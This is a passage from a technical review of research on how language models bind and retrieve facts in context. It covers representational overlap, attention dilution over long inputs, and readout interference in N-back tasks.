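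### Neighbours on a small grid

If bindings on separate tokens interfere, the most likely reason is that their vectors are too close together. This could happen in the grid that Dai and colleagues found, which has one direction for the order of the entities and another for the order of the relations. The ordering signal was strongest in the middle layers, roughly 10 to 20 in Llama3-8B-Instruct, and two to five directions were enough to capture it.

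The model uses this grid to find attributes. Dai and colleagues tested it with a question that gave one person's city as an example and asked for another person's city. When they moved the activation at the second person's name one step along the entity direction, the score of the original answer fell and the score of the next entity's attribute rose. Moving the example's activation along the relation direction similarly shifted the scores toward a different relation.

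The vectors for nearby places on the grid are more alike than random vectors would be. Meaning also affects the layout. Some texts said that a person worked in one job, served in another, and hated or disliked being in two others. The two jobs the person did had similar representations, and so did the two the person disliked. Facts with similar meanings may therefore be easier to confuse, even when they are clearly different in the text.

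Feng and Steinhardt showed that models confuse nearly identical binding IDs, so a grid of fixed size would cause more errors as more IDs were added to it. The model could avoid this by making the grid larger, and Dai and colleagues didn't measure how the spacing changes as IDs are added. But in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' lists, the representations of middle positions overlapped more as the number of groups grew.

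Dai and colleagues found a small number of directions partly because of their method. They looked for the directions that best predict two numbers, the order of the entity and the order of the relation, and a few directions are enough to do that. The model may also tell entities apart by their names or other features, which are not part of the grid. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that models may use other mechanisms alongside the grid.

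### Does overlap predict errors?

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether overlapping vectors lead to errors. For each trial, they recorded the queried pair's position in the list and how much the entities' vectors overlapped, then tried to predict whether the model would make an error. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen correct answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

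Position alone scored between 0.59 and 0.84 across seven models. Adding overlap changed the score by −0.0005 to +0.0048, so it barely helped once position was known.

The wrong answers aren't evidence of crosstalk either. If overlapping vectors caused the errors, models should tend to give the task of the entity whose vector overlaps most with the queried entity's. They did so in 12% to 19% of errors, compared with 20% expected by chance. Neighbouring items also weren't unusually common among the wrong answers, so position predicts when a model will fail but not which wrong answer it will give. Models may do worse on later items for reasons other than confusing neighbouring positions.

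An important limitation is that the test used only the vectors at the entities' names, which come before their tasks in the text. In four models, a probe identified the entity perfectly from this vector but identified its task no better than chance. Overlap between these vectors could still matter if they serve as addresses, but the test did not measure overlap between the vectors at the tasks, where the model could store the completed bindings. The filler before the question may also have caused errors unrelated to overlap.

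Overlap is also hard to measure. In seven of the eight models examined, an entity's position in the list accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the raw vectors, so overlap between raw vectors mostly reflects position and can't add much to a prediction that already includes it. When Ravulapalli and Chadha removed the average vector for each position, the mean squared cosine between entities was only 0.006 to 0.009, on a scale from 0 for perpendicular vectors to 1 for parallel ones.

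This correction weakens the case for crowding. Random vectors in d dimensions have a mean squared cosine of 1/d, so the corrected values match random vectors in about 110 to 170 dimensions. Even if the model added its bindings together in a space of that size, it would still get half its answers right at around 30 to 45 pairs. Crowding might therefore explain the limits of the models with the highest capacity, but not why others failed at three pairs.

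Other estimates of the dimension vary widely. In Qwen2.5-7B, one coordinate carried 54% of the variation that remained after the correction for position, and the participation ratio was only 1.3. The ratio rose to 35 after the researchers put all the coordinates on the same scale. With the same rescaling, it was 12 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 81 for the 14-billion-parameter model.

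Across the 29 models in the broad test, those whose entity vectors used more directions tended to hold more pairs (a correlation of 0.64), and those whose vectors overlapped more tended to hold fewer (−0.52). But the models come from only ten families, which also differ in training data and architecture. The median overlaps in this comparison, 0.39 for older models and 0.18 for newer ones, are also far above the corrected values. The code that produced these measurements has been lost, so nobody can check which tokens they came from.

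The final token of the question would be a better place to look for crosstalk. In five models, a probe there identified the retrieved task 51% to 86% of the time, compared with 4% by chance. Ravulapalli and Chadha propose repeating the geometric measurements at this token. A fairer test would also leave out the filler and compare the overlaps with the wrong answers the models give.

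## Is attention spread over too many tokens?

Attention weights sum to one, so every irrelevant token takes some weight from the token that holds the fact. This dilution causes errors when that token has too little weight left for the model to use the fact. Unlike crosstalk, dilution can cause errors even if the token still holds the fact perfectly.

### How the weight shrinks

Suppose the right token's score is higher than every other token's by a margin m, and the n − 1 other tokens all have the same score. Weights are proportional to exp(score), so if the right token counts as 1, each rival counts as e^(−m). The right token's weight is

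weight = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−m))

With a margin of 5, each rival gets less than 1% as much weight as the right token, but many rivals together can take a large share of the weight. For the right token to get a weight of 0.9 among n tokens, the margin must be m = ln(9(n − 1)).

| Tokens (n) | Weight on the right token when m = 5 | Margin needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 | 5.1 |
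| 1,000 | 0.13 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 13.7 |

The margin must therefore grow with the logarithm of the length. A text ten times as long needs a margin about 2.3 higher.

A model can't raise the margin forever, because its attention scores stay within a fixed range. A transformer has a finite vocabulary, and its layers can't turn a bounded set of vectors into an unbounded one. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a head's scores always stay within a range of width δ, every attention weight over n tokens lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n. Both bounds shrink to zero as n grows, so every head that attends to the whole text must eventually spread its attention across many tokens, however sharply it focuses on short texts.

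In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) expressed the result in terms of entropy, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. Entropy is highest, at ln n, when all n tokens get the same weight. They proved that with bounded scores, entropy divided by ln n approaches 1 as the text grows.

These theorems don't specify how long a text must be before the loss matters. Veličković and colleagues measured the range of attention scores in Gemma 2B on a computer program of about 4,000 tokens. The average head had a range of 5.7, so it could give no token more than about 7% of its attention. The widest range was 14.8, which could in principle keep a weight of 0.9 on one token among almost 300,000. How much dilution harms lookup therefore depends on which heads do it.

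### When low weight leads to an error

A weight of 0.13 on the right token doesn't have to cause an error, because attention averages the tokens' contents, and the contents of the other tokens can largely cancel out. In the example with 1,000 tokens, each of the other 999 has a weight of about 0.0009. If their contents are unrelated vectors of length 1, their weighted sum has a length of only about √999 × 0.0009, or 0.03. The right token's content, at 0.13, is more than four times as strong.

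When tokens have similar contents, those contents add up in the average rather than cancel. Suppose each token stands for one person, Ann loves pie, and the other 999 people love jam. With a margin of 5, the average contains 0.13 of pie and 0.87 of jam, so the model will probably answer "jam" when asked what Ann loves. If the 999 people all loved different foods, each of those foods would have a weight below 0.0009, compared with 0.13 for pie. Jam overtakes pie once about 148 people (e⁵) love it, regardless of how many unrelated tokens the text contains.

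Even when the contributions of competing tokens cancel out, the right content can become too weak, because the attention output shrinks while the residual stream it is added to may be as large as before. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) found this shrinkage in a one-layer model as inputs grew from 16 tokens to about 16,000. Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, partly made up for it. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) reports that normalising the output of attention may help on algorithmic tasks.

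### A crowd or a few close rivals?

A single wrong token can take as much attention from the right token as many wrong tokens combined, if its score is close to the right token's. A wrong token that scores 1 below the right one takes 27% of the weight the two share. It would take about 55 wrong tokens, each scoring 5 below the right one, to take the same share. The errors should also differ, because one high-scoring wrong token pulls the answer towards its own content, while many unrelated tokens weaken the right answer without favouring any particular wrong one.

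Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, worked out how much sharpening each case requires. Sharpening means multiplying all the scores by the same number, which widens the margins. In a simple case, g tokens, including the right one, lie within a distance δ of the top score, and all the others lie at a larger distance τ. The multiplier at which attention starts to settle on the top token is then on the scale of

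the larger of ln(g)/δ and ln(n)/τ

With three rivals at a distance of 0.5, the first term is ln(4)/0.5, or 2.8. With 100,000 tokens at a distance of 5, the second term is 2.3. The three close rivals therefore need more sharpening than the 100,000 distant tokens. The result is exact only in the limit of very long texts, so these numbers are a rough guide. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) also concludes, from a model with random keys, that the closest rivals determine how sharp attention must be.

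Adding distractors also makes it more likely that one of them will score close to the right token by chance. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* models the scores of N distractors as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. As with crosstalk noise, the highest score is roughly σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, which is 3.0σ for 100 distractors and 5.3σ for a million. The right token therefore needs a higher score to stay above all the distractors as N grows.

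The paper's tests rejected the normal distribution. In Llama-3-8B, the highest scores were still within 7% of the formula for 20 to 100 distractors, but this is partly a coincidence. The formula is too high for so few distractors, since the highest of even 100 normal draws averages only about 2.5σ.

The paper's test with near-copies of the target sentence is also inconclusive. The copies differed from it only in the number, so nothing in the question showed which number was right. With two copies, accuracy was 0.33, the same as picking one of the three numbers at random. The formula may explain why large numbers of competing tokens are risky, but it hasn't been tested as a predictor of when models fail.

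### A small share of misleading passages

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, tested the effect of close rivals in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each text had one passage that answered the question. The researchers filled the rest with close rivals and weaker distractors, varying the proportions but not the total length. The close rivals were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search had found for the question but that didn't contain the answer. The weaker distractors were either random Wikipedia passages or repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky.

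Accuracy dropped steeply with the first hard distractors and then levelled off. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B at 128,000 tokens, the first 10% of hard distractors caused 58% of the total loss. If every hard distractor did the same damage, the first 10% would have caused 10% of the loss. Most combinations of model, length and question set showed a similar pattern. However, 10% of a text this long is still about 100 passages.

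The researchers then measured scores in the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that are most involved in retrieval. The right passage scored 7 to 10 higher than the repeated sentences but only 2 to 3 higher than the hard distractors. The two margins differed by 5.8 on average, so a token in a hard distractor got about 340 times (e^5.8) as much weight as one in a repeated sentence. When 10% of the distractors were hard, the hard ones got about 97% of the total weight on distractors.

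An illustration with round numbers shows why the first few matter most. Take 1,000 distractor passages, each as long as the right one, and let the right passage lead the easy ones by 8.5 and the hard ones by 2.5:

| Hard passages out of 1,000 | Weight on the right passage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 |

When a text is full of hard passages, removing half of them helps little, because the right passage still gets only 2% of the attention weight.

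Another result fits this account less well. Gao and colleagues shortened texts from 131,000 tokens to 27,000 while keeping the share of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose as the texts got shorter but hardly changed with the share of hard distractors. The formula predicts similar weights on the right passage in a long text with 20% hard distractors and a short text with 80%, because the two contain about the same number of them. Hard distractors may have lost some of their advantage over easy ones as they became more common, which would explain part of the result. But length probably also reduced accuracy in some other way.

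### Ten thousand documents at once

Dilution should be most severe in the longest texts. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 600-million-parameter model to find the document that answers a question. The model has to give the document's random four-digit code, so it must keep each code linked to the right document. They trained it with 256 documents at a time and tested it with up to 10,000, or about a million tokens.

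In this model, a document's tokens can attend only to tokens in the same document. Adding documents therefore can't change how the model represents the ones already there. If adding documents lowers accuracy, the cause must be how the model uses the documents when it answers the question.

On a set of web search questions, accuracy fell from 96% with 500 documents to 44% with 2,500 and 0.2% with 10,000. Dilution doesn't explain all of this decline, because the larger collections also contained more documents that closely resembled the right one. The accuracy of a conventional search system built from the same base model fell from 96% to 20%. That system compares the question with one vector per document and picks the best match, so the other documents can't dilute it. Dilution is needed to explain only the gap between 20% and 0.2%.

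To find the cause of this gap, the researchers looked at layer 19, where the model begins to settle on a code. They split the attention output into the part that came from the right document and the part that came from all the others, and measured the length of each vector:

| Documents | From the right document | From all the others | Right document's share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 43.0 | 17.5 | 0.91 |
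| 2,500 | 7.6 | 33.6 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 29.9 | 0.01 |

The total output shrank by only 36%, so the contents of the wrong documents replaced the right content with a mixture of about the same size instead of cancelling each other out.

Dilution alone would leave the right document with the highest attention score, but other documents often scored higher. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads ranked the right document first for 33% of questions, while the model gave the right code for 19%. With 10,000 documents, at least one head ranked the right document first for only 8%. Diluted attention in earlier layers might have made the queries in later layers less accurate, but these measurements can't show whether it did.

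The stronger evidence for dilution comes from changing the model's attention. One change, length-aware softmax, multiplies the scores by s × ln N, where N is the number of documents and s is a number the model learns. If the right document leads by Δ before the change, its weight becomes about

1 / (1 + N^(1 − sΔ))

This no longer falls towards zero as N grows, if sΔ is greater than 1. Another change, document-level sparse attention, ranks the documents by their attention scores at layer 16 and lets later layers attend only to the 256 highest-scoring ones. The researchers also tried an attention sink, an extra slot that absorbs weight when no document has a high score. The table gives the percentage of right answers on three sets of questions, each with its largest collection of documents (8,607 for Natural Questions and 10,000 for the other two). Some figures in the paper's text differ from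 these by up to two percentage points.

| Method | Web search (MS MARCO) | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Attention sink | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Length-aware softmax | 16.5 | 56.8 | 30.3 |
| Sparse attention | 18.8 | 78.5 | 34.6 |
| Length-aware and sparse | 20.5 | 72.5 | 34.3 |
| Conventional search | 20.2 | 79.5 | 39.6 |

Sparse attention closed most of the gap to conventional search on all three sets, which strongly suggests that competition from too many documents caused most of the collapse. The model also needed little attention on the right document. On the web search questions, length-aware softmax raised that document's share of the attention weight in layer 19 from 0.0018 to only 0.019, yet accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly that of conventional search.

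Even with both changes, the model's score on a separate test with short biographies fell from 50% with 46 biographies to 13.5% with 10,000. Conventional search did worse, scoring 2.9% with 10,000.

Gollapudi and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model they had not trained for the task. Its score fell from 95% with 500 documents to 16% with 10,000. Conventional search declined similarly, so the harder questions could explain most of the drop without dilution.

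### Sharper attention and better ranking

Sharpening attention helps only if the right token already has the highest score. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Sharpening attention whenever it became too spread out raised accuracy with 1,024 items only to 57.7%.

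*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) took sharpening to its limit on the same task by having the networks read only the highest-scoring item. That removes dilution completely, but the networks were still right for only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items. In large sets, the top items are so close that small errors in the scores put the wrong one first.

Sharpening can also reduce accuracy in a model trained without it. When Gao and colleagues sharpened the attention of Llama-3.1-8B after training, accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. They suggest that the change disrupted the rest of the model's computation. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified transformer that too much sharpening makes each token attend only to itself, while too little makes the tokens' vectors all collapse towards one direction. The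 boundary between these failures is a multiplier of ln n. Some Qwen models already use this kind of scaling for long texts.

Vasylenko and colleagues changed the attention rule so that tokens with low scores get a weight of exactly zero. In an adaptive version, the model also learns how strongly to scale the scores as the text grows. The researchers trained small models on 64-token texts to look up the values of several keys, then tested them on much longer texts. This is a binding task whose load can grow with the length of the text.

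| Attention | 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 97.8% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| Length-aware softmax | 98.3% | 90.6% | 26.7% |
| Zeros for low scores | 92.7% | 66.8% | 9.3% |
| Adaptive version | 99.6% | 99.0% | 95.3% |

A simpler rule that always kept the 32 highest-scoring tokens scored zero at all three lengths, so ignoring most of the text is not enough.

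In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two sparse models they had trained, each with 345 million parameters and the same way of encoding position. Attention stayed about equally concentrated in both as the text grew to 64,000 tokens. But on a test with several competing keys at 128,000 tokens, one scored 88% and the other 2%. The weaker model became much worse at ranking first the block of text that contained the answer. Its attention was still concentrated, but often in the wrong place, so spreading attention over too many tokens can't be its main problem.

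### What dilution can explain in a list of facts

Twenty short facts take up about 100 tokens. If the right token's attention score is 7 higher than the others', the low end of what Gao and colleagues measured for easy text, it gets more than 90% of the attention weight. The number of tokens therefore can't be the main limit on keeping the facts in such a list apart.

But the facts in a list are more alike than that, so the margin between them may be smaller. If the right fact's score were only 2.5 higher than the scores of the 19 others, its weight would be 0.39 and each of the others would have 0.03. The right fact's weight would still be 12 times as large as any other. The model would choose a wrong fact only if that fact's score came much closer to the right one's, for example because of a similar name or a blurred position. The error would then come from one similar fact rather than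 from attention being spread over many.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026), similar statements lowered a model's accuracy more than length did. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a text and asked Qwen2.5-1.5B for the code. When the surrounding text was neutral, the model scored at least 96% at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. When it consisted of statements about other codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. But these statements used only 51 different nouns, so the long texts gave many different codes for the river, and the question no longer had one right answer.

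The shorter texts are more informative about binding. When no other statement gave a code for the river, five models of up to 3 billion parameters scored between 97% and 100%. Judging by how often the nouns repeated, a text of 512 tokens held about 40 statements. So these models could pick the right statement from dozens in the same format with few errors.

Liu also measured how much attention the right statement received. Across all the trials, this predicted the model's loss of confidence in the right answer far better than the length of the text did. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost little confidence until the statement's share of attention fell to about 0.35. But in texts without contradictory codes, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation in this loss. The overall result therefore mostly reflects contradictions and is weak evidence that dilution causes binding errors.

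Larger models can keep even more facts apart. In one test from *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, the context contained 300 records of the form "X's castle is Y", totaling about 20,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 answered 97% of questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 89%. Both scored 100% when unrelated notes of the same length replaced the other records, so the similar format caused the errors. The test was small, and its characters came from famous novels, so the models may have known some of the answers from training.

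Ravulapalli and Chadha found large losses with eight pairs after only 256 tokens of filler. Dilution could have contributed if their models had small margins, but they did not measure the margins. In a text of about 300 tokens, a margin of 7 would give the right token an attention weight of 0.79, while a margin of 5 would give it only 0.33.

Liu's results also cast doubt on a test by Du and colleagues, in which accuracy fell even when they hid the filler from the model's attention. When Liu hid filler from Qwen2.5-1.5B in the same way, accuracy fell by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, but the same filler did no harm when it was left visible. Hiding the filler leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which training doesn't include, so the losses may have come from the gap rather than the length of the input.

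In very long contexts, dilution becomes a serious limit even for facts that are easy to tell apart. A margin of 9 is near the top of the range that Gao and colleagues measured for easy text. It gives the right token 99% of the attention weight among 100 tokens but less than 1% among a million.

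## Do models find the right item and then misread it?

In readout interference, a model finds the right item, but the content of other items influences its decision. Recall curves can't isolate this failure. The most detailed test uses the N-back task from psychology.

In this task, a person sees a stream of letters and says for each one whether it matches the letter N places earlier. The current letter is the query, and the letter N places earlier is the target. With N = 2 and the last letter as the query, the possible cases look like this:

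| Letters so far | Target | Right answer | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| K T F T | T | match | match |
| T K F T | K | no match | lure (T is three places back) |
| K F T T | F | no match | lure (T is one place back) |
| K F D T | F | no match | ordinary non-match |

A lure is a non-match in which the query's letter appears at the wrong position, usually N − 1 or N + 1 back. A model that tracks only which letters appeared recently, and not their positions, can't distinguish lures from matches. The task therefore tests whether the model binds each letter to its position. *From task-general towards task-specific cognitive operations in a few minutes?*, a psychology paper, describes the task as a test of "arbitrary bindings between items and their positions".

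The n-back task differs from tracking entities and their attributes. The model answers yes or no instead of naming an item, and a letter's distance from the query changes with every new letter. A higher N gives people more letters to remember, but a language model has the whole sequence in its context whatever N is. For the model, N therefore changes which position it must check without changing the load, K, which is the number of letters it must keep apart.

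When most letters are non-matches, a model can get high accuracy by always answering "no match". Researchers therefore measure sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"). This is the distance between a model's average score for matches and its average score for non-matches, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They usually estimate it from two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of matches that the model calls matches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it calls matches. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. A model that can't tell matches from non-matches has a d′ of 0. If it favours neither answer, a d′ of 1 means it is right 69% of the time, 2 means 84%, and 3 means 93%.

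### Too little precision or too much interference?

In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang proposed that attention limits performance on this task. If a model can't attend precisely to the position N back, some of its attention falls on neighbouring letters, and it may read one of those instead. This precision account combines position confusion with attention dilution.

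Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion. They found that a varied set of pretrained models did worse as the memory load rose, and that recent items biased the answers, as they do in people. The models represented several items in an entangled form and had to suppress the irrelevant ones to answer correctly, rather than simply copying the relevant item from the context. Performance improved when the researchers suppressed information about the items' content.

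This entanglement resembles crosstalk, but it needn't mean storage is full. Each letter still has its own token, and the problem may begin only when the model combines several letters to make a decision. Xiong and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer that solved their tasks perfectly, so the transformer design doesn't force these errors. The pretrained models must have learned a worse method.

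Both accounts predict errors on lures, so Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, looked inside the models for differences. Gong tested 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a short instruction, three solved sequences and a 24-letter test sequence with four lures. Every letter had its own line, followed by "m" for a match or "-" for a non-match. Gong filled in the earlier answers correctly, so a model's mistakes couldn't build on each other.

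Median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. A model that favours neither answer would be about 90% correct at a d′ of 2.57 and 60% correct at 0.52. The d′ of the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 4.28 to 1.15. At N = 2, the median model labelled 79% of the lures at neighbouring places as matches, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

Some of these errors could come from misunderstanding the task. Hu and Lewis, in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024), found that differences in task understanding explained part of the gap between strong and weak models. Gong checked whether the models were following a rule with a different N, such as answering a 4-back task as if it were 3-back. In 76 of 90 cases, the correct rule fitted the answers best. The other 14 all involved small models at N = 4 or higher, so misunderstanding can't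 explain the errors at N = 2 and 3.

Hu and Lewis also report evidence for the precision account. Better models tended to pay more attention to the letter they had to retrieve. By their measure, this attention peaked at 72% in Qwen2-72B and 39% in Qwen1.5-14B, but stayed below 10% in two Llama models. This is only a correlation, and a model that understands the task better might also attend better.

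### Where attention goes when the answer is wrong

To find the attention heads that matter for the task, Gong used pairs of sequences that differed only in the target letter, which changed the right answer. Gong then copied one head's output from the model's run on one sequence into its run on the other, to measure how much the answer depended on that head. One head usually mattered much more than the others. At N = 2, copying its output restored between 16% and 73% of the difference between the two runs, depending on the model.

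Gong then examined misses, the matches that a model called non-matches. Attention counted as on target if the target's line received at least as much as either neighbouring line. Across the five most important heads, attention was off target on a median of only 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. On 41% to 57% of misses, depending on N, attention was on target but the heads' outputs already favoured the wrong answer. On 27% to 43%, attention was on target and the outputs favoured the right answer, but later layers lost it.

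Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in the study, is an important exception to these medians. Its attention was off target on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3, so Gong's conclusion that models find the target even when they miss the match doesn't hold for this model, at least for the heads measured. Those heads also matter less in this model. When Gong replaced the outputs of its ten most important heads with their averages, d′ fell by 0.17 to 0.48, compared with a median of 0.93 across all models. Other heads may find the target, but the measurements can't show whether they do.

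Misses are also an easy test of attention. On a match, the target is the same letter as the query, so a head that just looks for that letter will usually find the target without knowing how far back it is. The heads do seem to work this way, since they attended to the target on about 90% of correctly answered matches but only about 25% of correctly answered non-matches.

Lures are a harder test because an attention head must use the letter's position to avoid them. When models wrongly called a lure a match, a neighbouring line received more attention than the target in 91% to 96% of cases. This looks like the error the precision account predicts.

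Gong replies that a head searching for a letter should be expected to land on the lure, because that is where the letter is. The mistake is then to call it a match without checking how far back it is. To see whether the models had the information for this check, Gong trained linear probes on the activations at the query to tell matches from lures. The table gives the median AUROC for each, where 0.5 is chance:

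| Score | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own preference for "match" | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Probe at its best layer | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The probes correctly identified a median of 95% of the lures that models wrongly called matches at N = 2, and 86% at N = 3. The information that marked them as lures was clearest in the middle layers and faded towards the output. The models may barely use this information, as with the traits in Bogdan and Lindsey's prior-entity slot.

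This reply is only partly convincing. The probes show that the models had computed the matching letter's position, so their errors don't come from lacking that information. But the heads could have used it to avoid the lure, and they didn't. The failure could be in the heads' search, in the final decision, or in both. It would be useful to check how often attention lands on lures that the models correctly rejected. If it lands on those just as often, then attending to a lure doesn't cause the error, which comes later.

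### Sharpening attention and removing letters

Gong next changed the models' activations to see which kind of change would improve their answers. One test sharpened the attention of the three most important heads. Another was meant to reduce interference. For this, Gong found the 19 directions in the residual stream that best distinguish the 20 letters used, and halved every earlier letter's component along them in every layer, except the target's. This weakened the information about which letter each of the other items was, but kept the information about its place.

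| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Blur every earlier letter except the target | +0.60 |
| Remove random directions instead | −0.03 |
| Blur the target instead | −1.54 |

The figure for blurring the target covers only N = 2 and 3, while the others cover N = 2 to 4. Blurring the other letters raised d′ in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. In Qwen2.5-14B at N = 3, it raised d′ from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than the unmodified model's d′ at N = 2.

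Gong also tried sharpening or flattening the attention of every head at once. Some flattening worked best in 19 of 30 cases and sharpening in only two, so attention that is too diffuse is unlikely to be the main problem.

Gong explains the difference between the two interventions with a simple model of the decision. The decision combines a real signal, which says whether the query matches the target, with leaked content from other letters and unrelated noise. In simplified notation,

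d′ = (S + β) / √(D² + Z²)

Here S is the separation between matches and non-matches that the real signal produces. The term β is the average shift caused by the other letters, and it is negative when lures make non-matches look like matches. D is the standard deviation of the leaked content, and Z is that of the unrelated noise. If an intervention removes a share α of the leaked content, then

d′ = (S + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²D² + Z²)

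When β is zero or negative, removing more of the content raises d′ by reducing the bias towards "match" and making the scores less variable.

Many heads in many layers write this leaked content. Sharpening one head can remove at most what that head leaks, while blurring the letters reduces the leak from every head. With the invented values S = 3, β = −1, D = 1 and Z = 0.75, d′ starts at 1.6. It rises to 1.7 if one head writes 5% of the leaked content and sharpening removes all of that 5%, and to 2.8 if blurring halves what every head leaks.

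The model doesn't fit every result. It predicts that complete removal should work best, which would give a d′ of 4.0 in this example. In the real models, half removal gained 0.60 and complete removal gained only 0.46. One possible reason is that complete removal damages other computations that use the same directions.

### What the successful intervention leaves open

The argument about sharpening works best when a head already attends mostly to the target, because little of its attention then goes to other items. On most lure errors, the heads attend more to a neighbour than to the target, and sharpening can't change which item ranks first. The small gain is therefore good evidence against attention dilution but weak evidence about whether the heads attend to the wrong place.

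Blurring the letters doesn't settle this question either. It acts in every layer, so it changes the letters before many of the heads attend to them. A head that attends to Ts is less likely to attend to a blurred T in the wrong place. Blurring would therefore help whether attention went to the wrong item or went to the right item while other letters also influenced the decision.

The improvement came mainly from fewer false alarms. Their median rate fell from 0.23 to 0.09 at N = 2 and 3, while the hit rate rose only from 0.81 to 0.83. Ordinary non-matches had caused few false alarms, so most of the reduction must come from false alarms on lures, the errors in which attention was usually off target.

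The experimenter also has to know where the target is to spare it, which in effect marks the correct letter for the model. Gong presents the intervention as a causal test, not a practical remedy. It shows that the other letters cause many of the errors, but not at which step.

Xiong and colleagues removed only a single direction, at the positions where the model answers. When Gong repeated this, d′ rose by a median of 0.11. This intervention is closer to a test of the decision itself than Gong's method is, but it removes so much less that the smaller gain is hard to interpret. A better test would blur the other letters only after the heads have read them.

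### What one layer can't compare

The precision account began with very small transformers, so Gong also trained some from scratch. In those with one attention layer and no residual stream, average d′ fell from 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6.

These models have difficulty even when they attend to exactly the right place. Their output is a weighted average of the letters' vectors, and with fixed weights, an average can't show whether two letters are equal. Suppose the model scores each pair by adding one number for the query's letter and another for the target's. For the letters B and F, the matches are BB and FF, and the non-matches are BF and FB. The two matches use the same four numbers as the two non-matches, so their average scores are equal.

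Gong confirmed this by making trained models split their attention in a fixed way between the query and the target. This gave the models perfect information about the target's position, but their d′ dropped to almost zero. A one-layer model has to detect a match through a change in attention, for example by attending more to the target when its letter matches the query. Across 300 models, those whose attention to the target differed more between matches and non-matches did better (correlation 0.62).

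Even in these models, the decline with N doesn't seem to come from blurred positions. Gong measured the margin by which attention scores favoured the right position over its neighbours. If blur caused the decline, this margin should shrink as N grows, but it rose from 4.5 at N = 1 to 6.7 at N = 5, then fell to 3.6 at N = 6. It also had almost no correlation with d′ or with errors on lures.

A second layer removes the difficulty. The first layer can copy the letter that appeared N places earlier to the query's token, and the second can compare the two letters directly. Two-layer models with a residual stream and learned position codes scored between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N, which is nearly perfect. With rotary codes, which Pythia and Qwen2.5 use, they scored between 4.5 and 5.9.

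The method requires a way to pick out a particular distance. Two-layer models with no position code, or with one that favours nearby tokens, scored only 1.3 to 1.8.

The pretrained models in the study have between 6 and 48 layers, which is enough for this method. They presumably never learned to use it reliably because ordinary text seldom requires comparing a letter with the one exactly N places back. Their N-back scores may therefore understate how well they keep apart facts of a kind common in training.

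### Wrong answers about entities

The closest test of this question for entity binding is by Ravulapalli and colleagues, who gave 16 models eight entity-task pairs, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one entity. They trained probes to read the right task from the activation at the question's final token. If the probe succeeds when the model answers wrongly, information about the right task probably reached that token but did not determine the answer.

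When the model answered wrongly, the median probe accuracy was 0.29, compared with 0.125 for picking one of the eight tasks at random. After allowing for lucky guesses, the probe recovered the binding in about a fifth of the errors. Gong's probes did far better, identifying 95% of lure errors at N = 2, but they chose between only two options.

In the other four fifths, the right task may never have reached the final token, or it may have been there in a form the probe couldn't detect. Each probe was trained on only 400 examples, with 25 possible tasks, so it could easily have missed some bindings.

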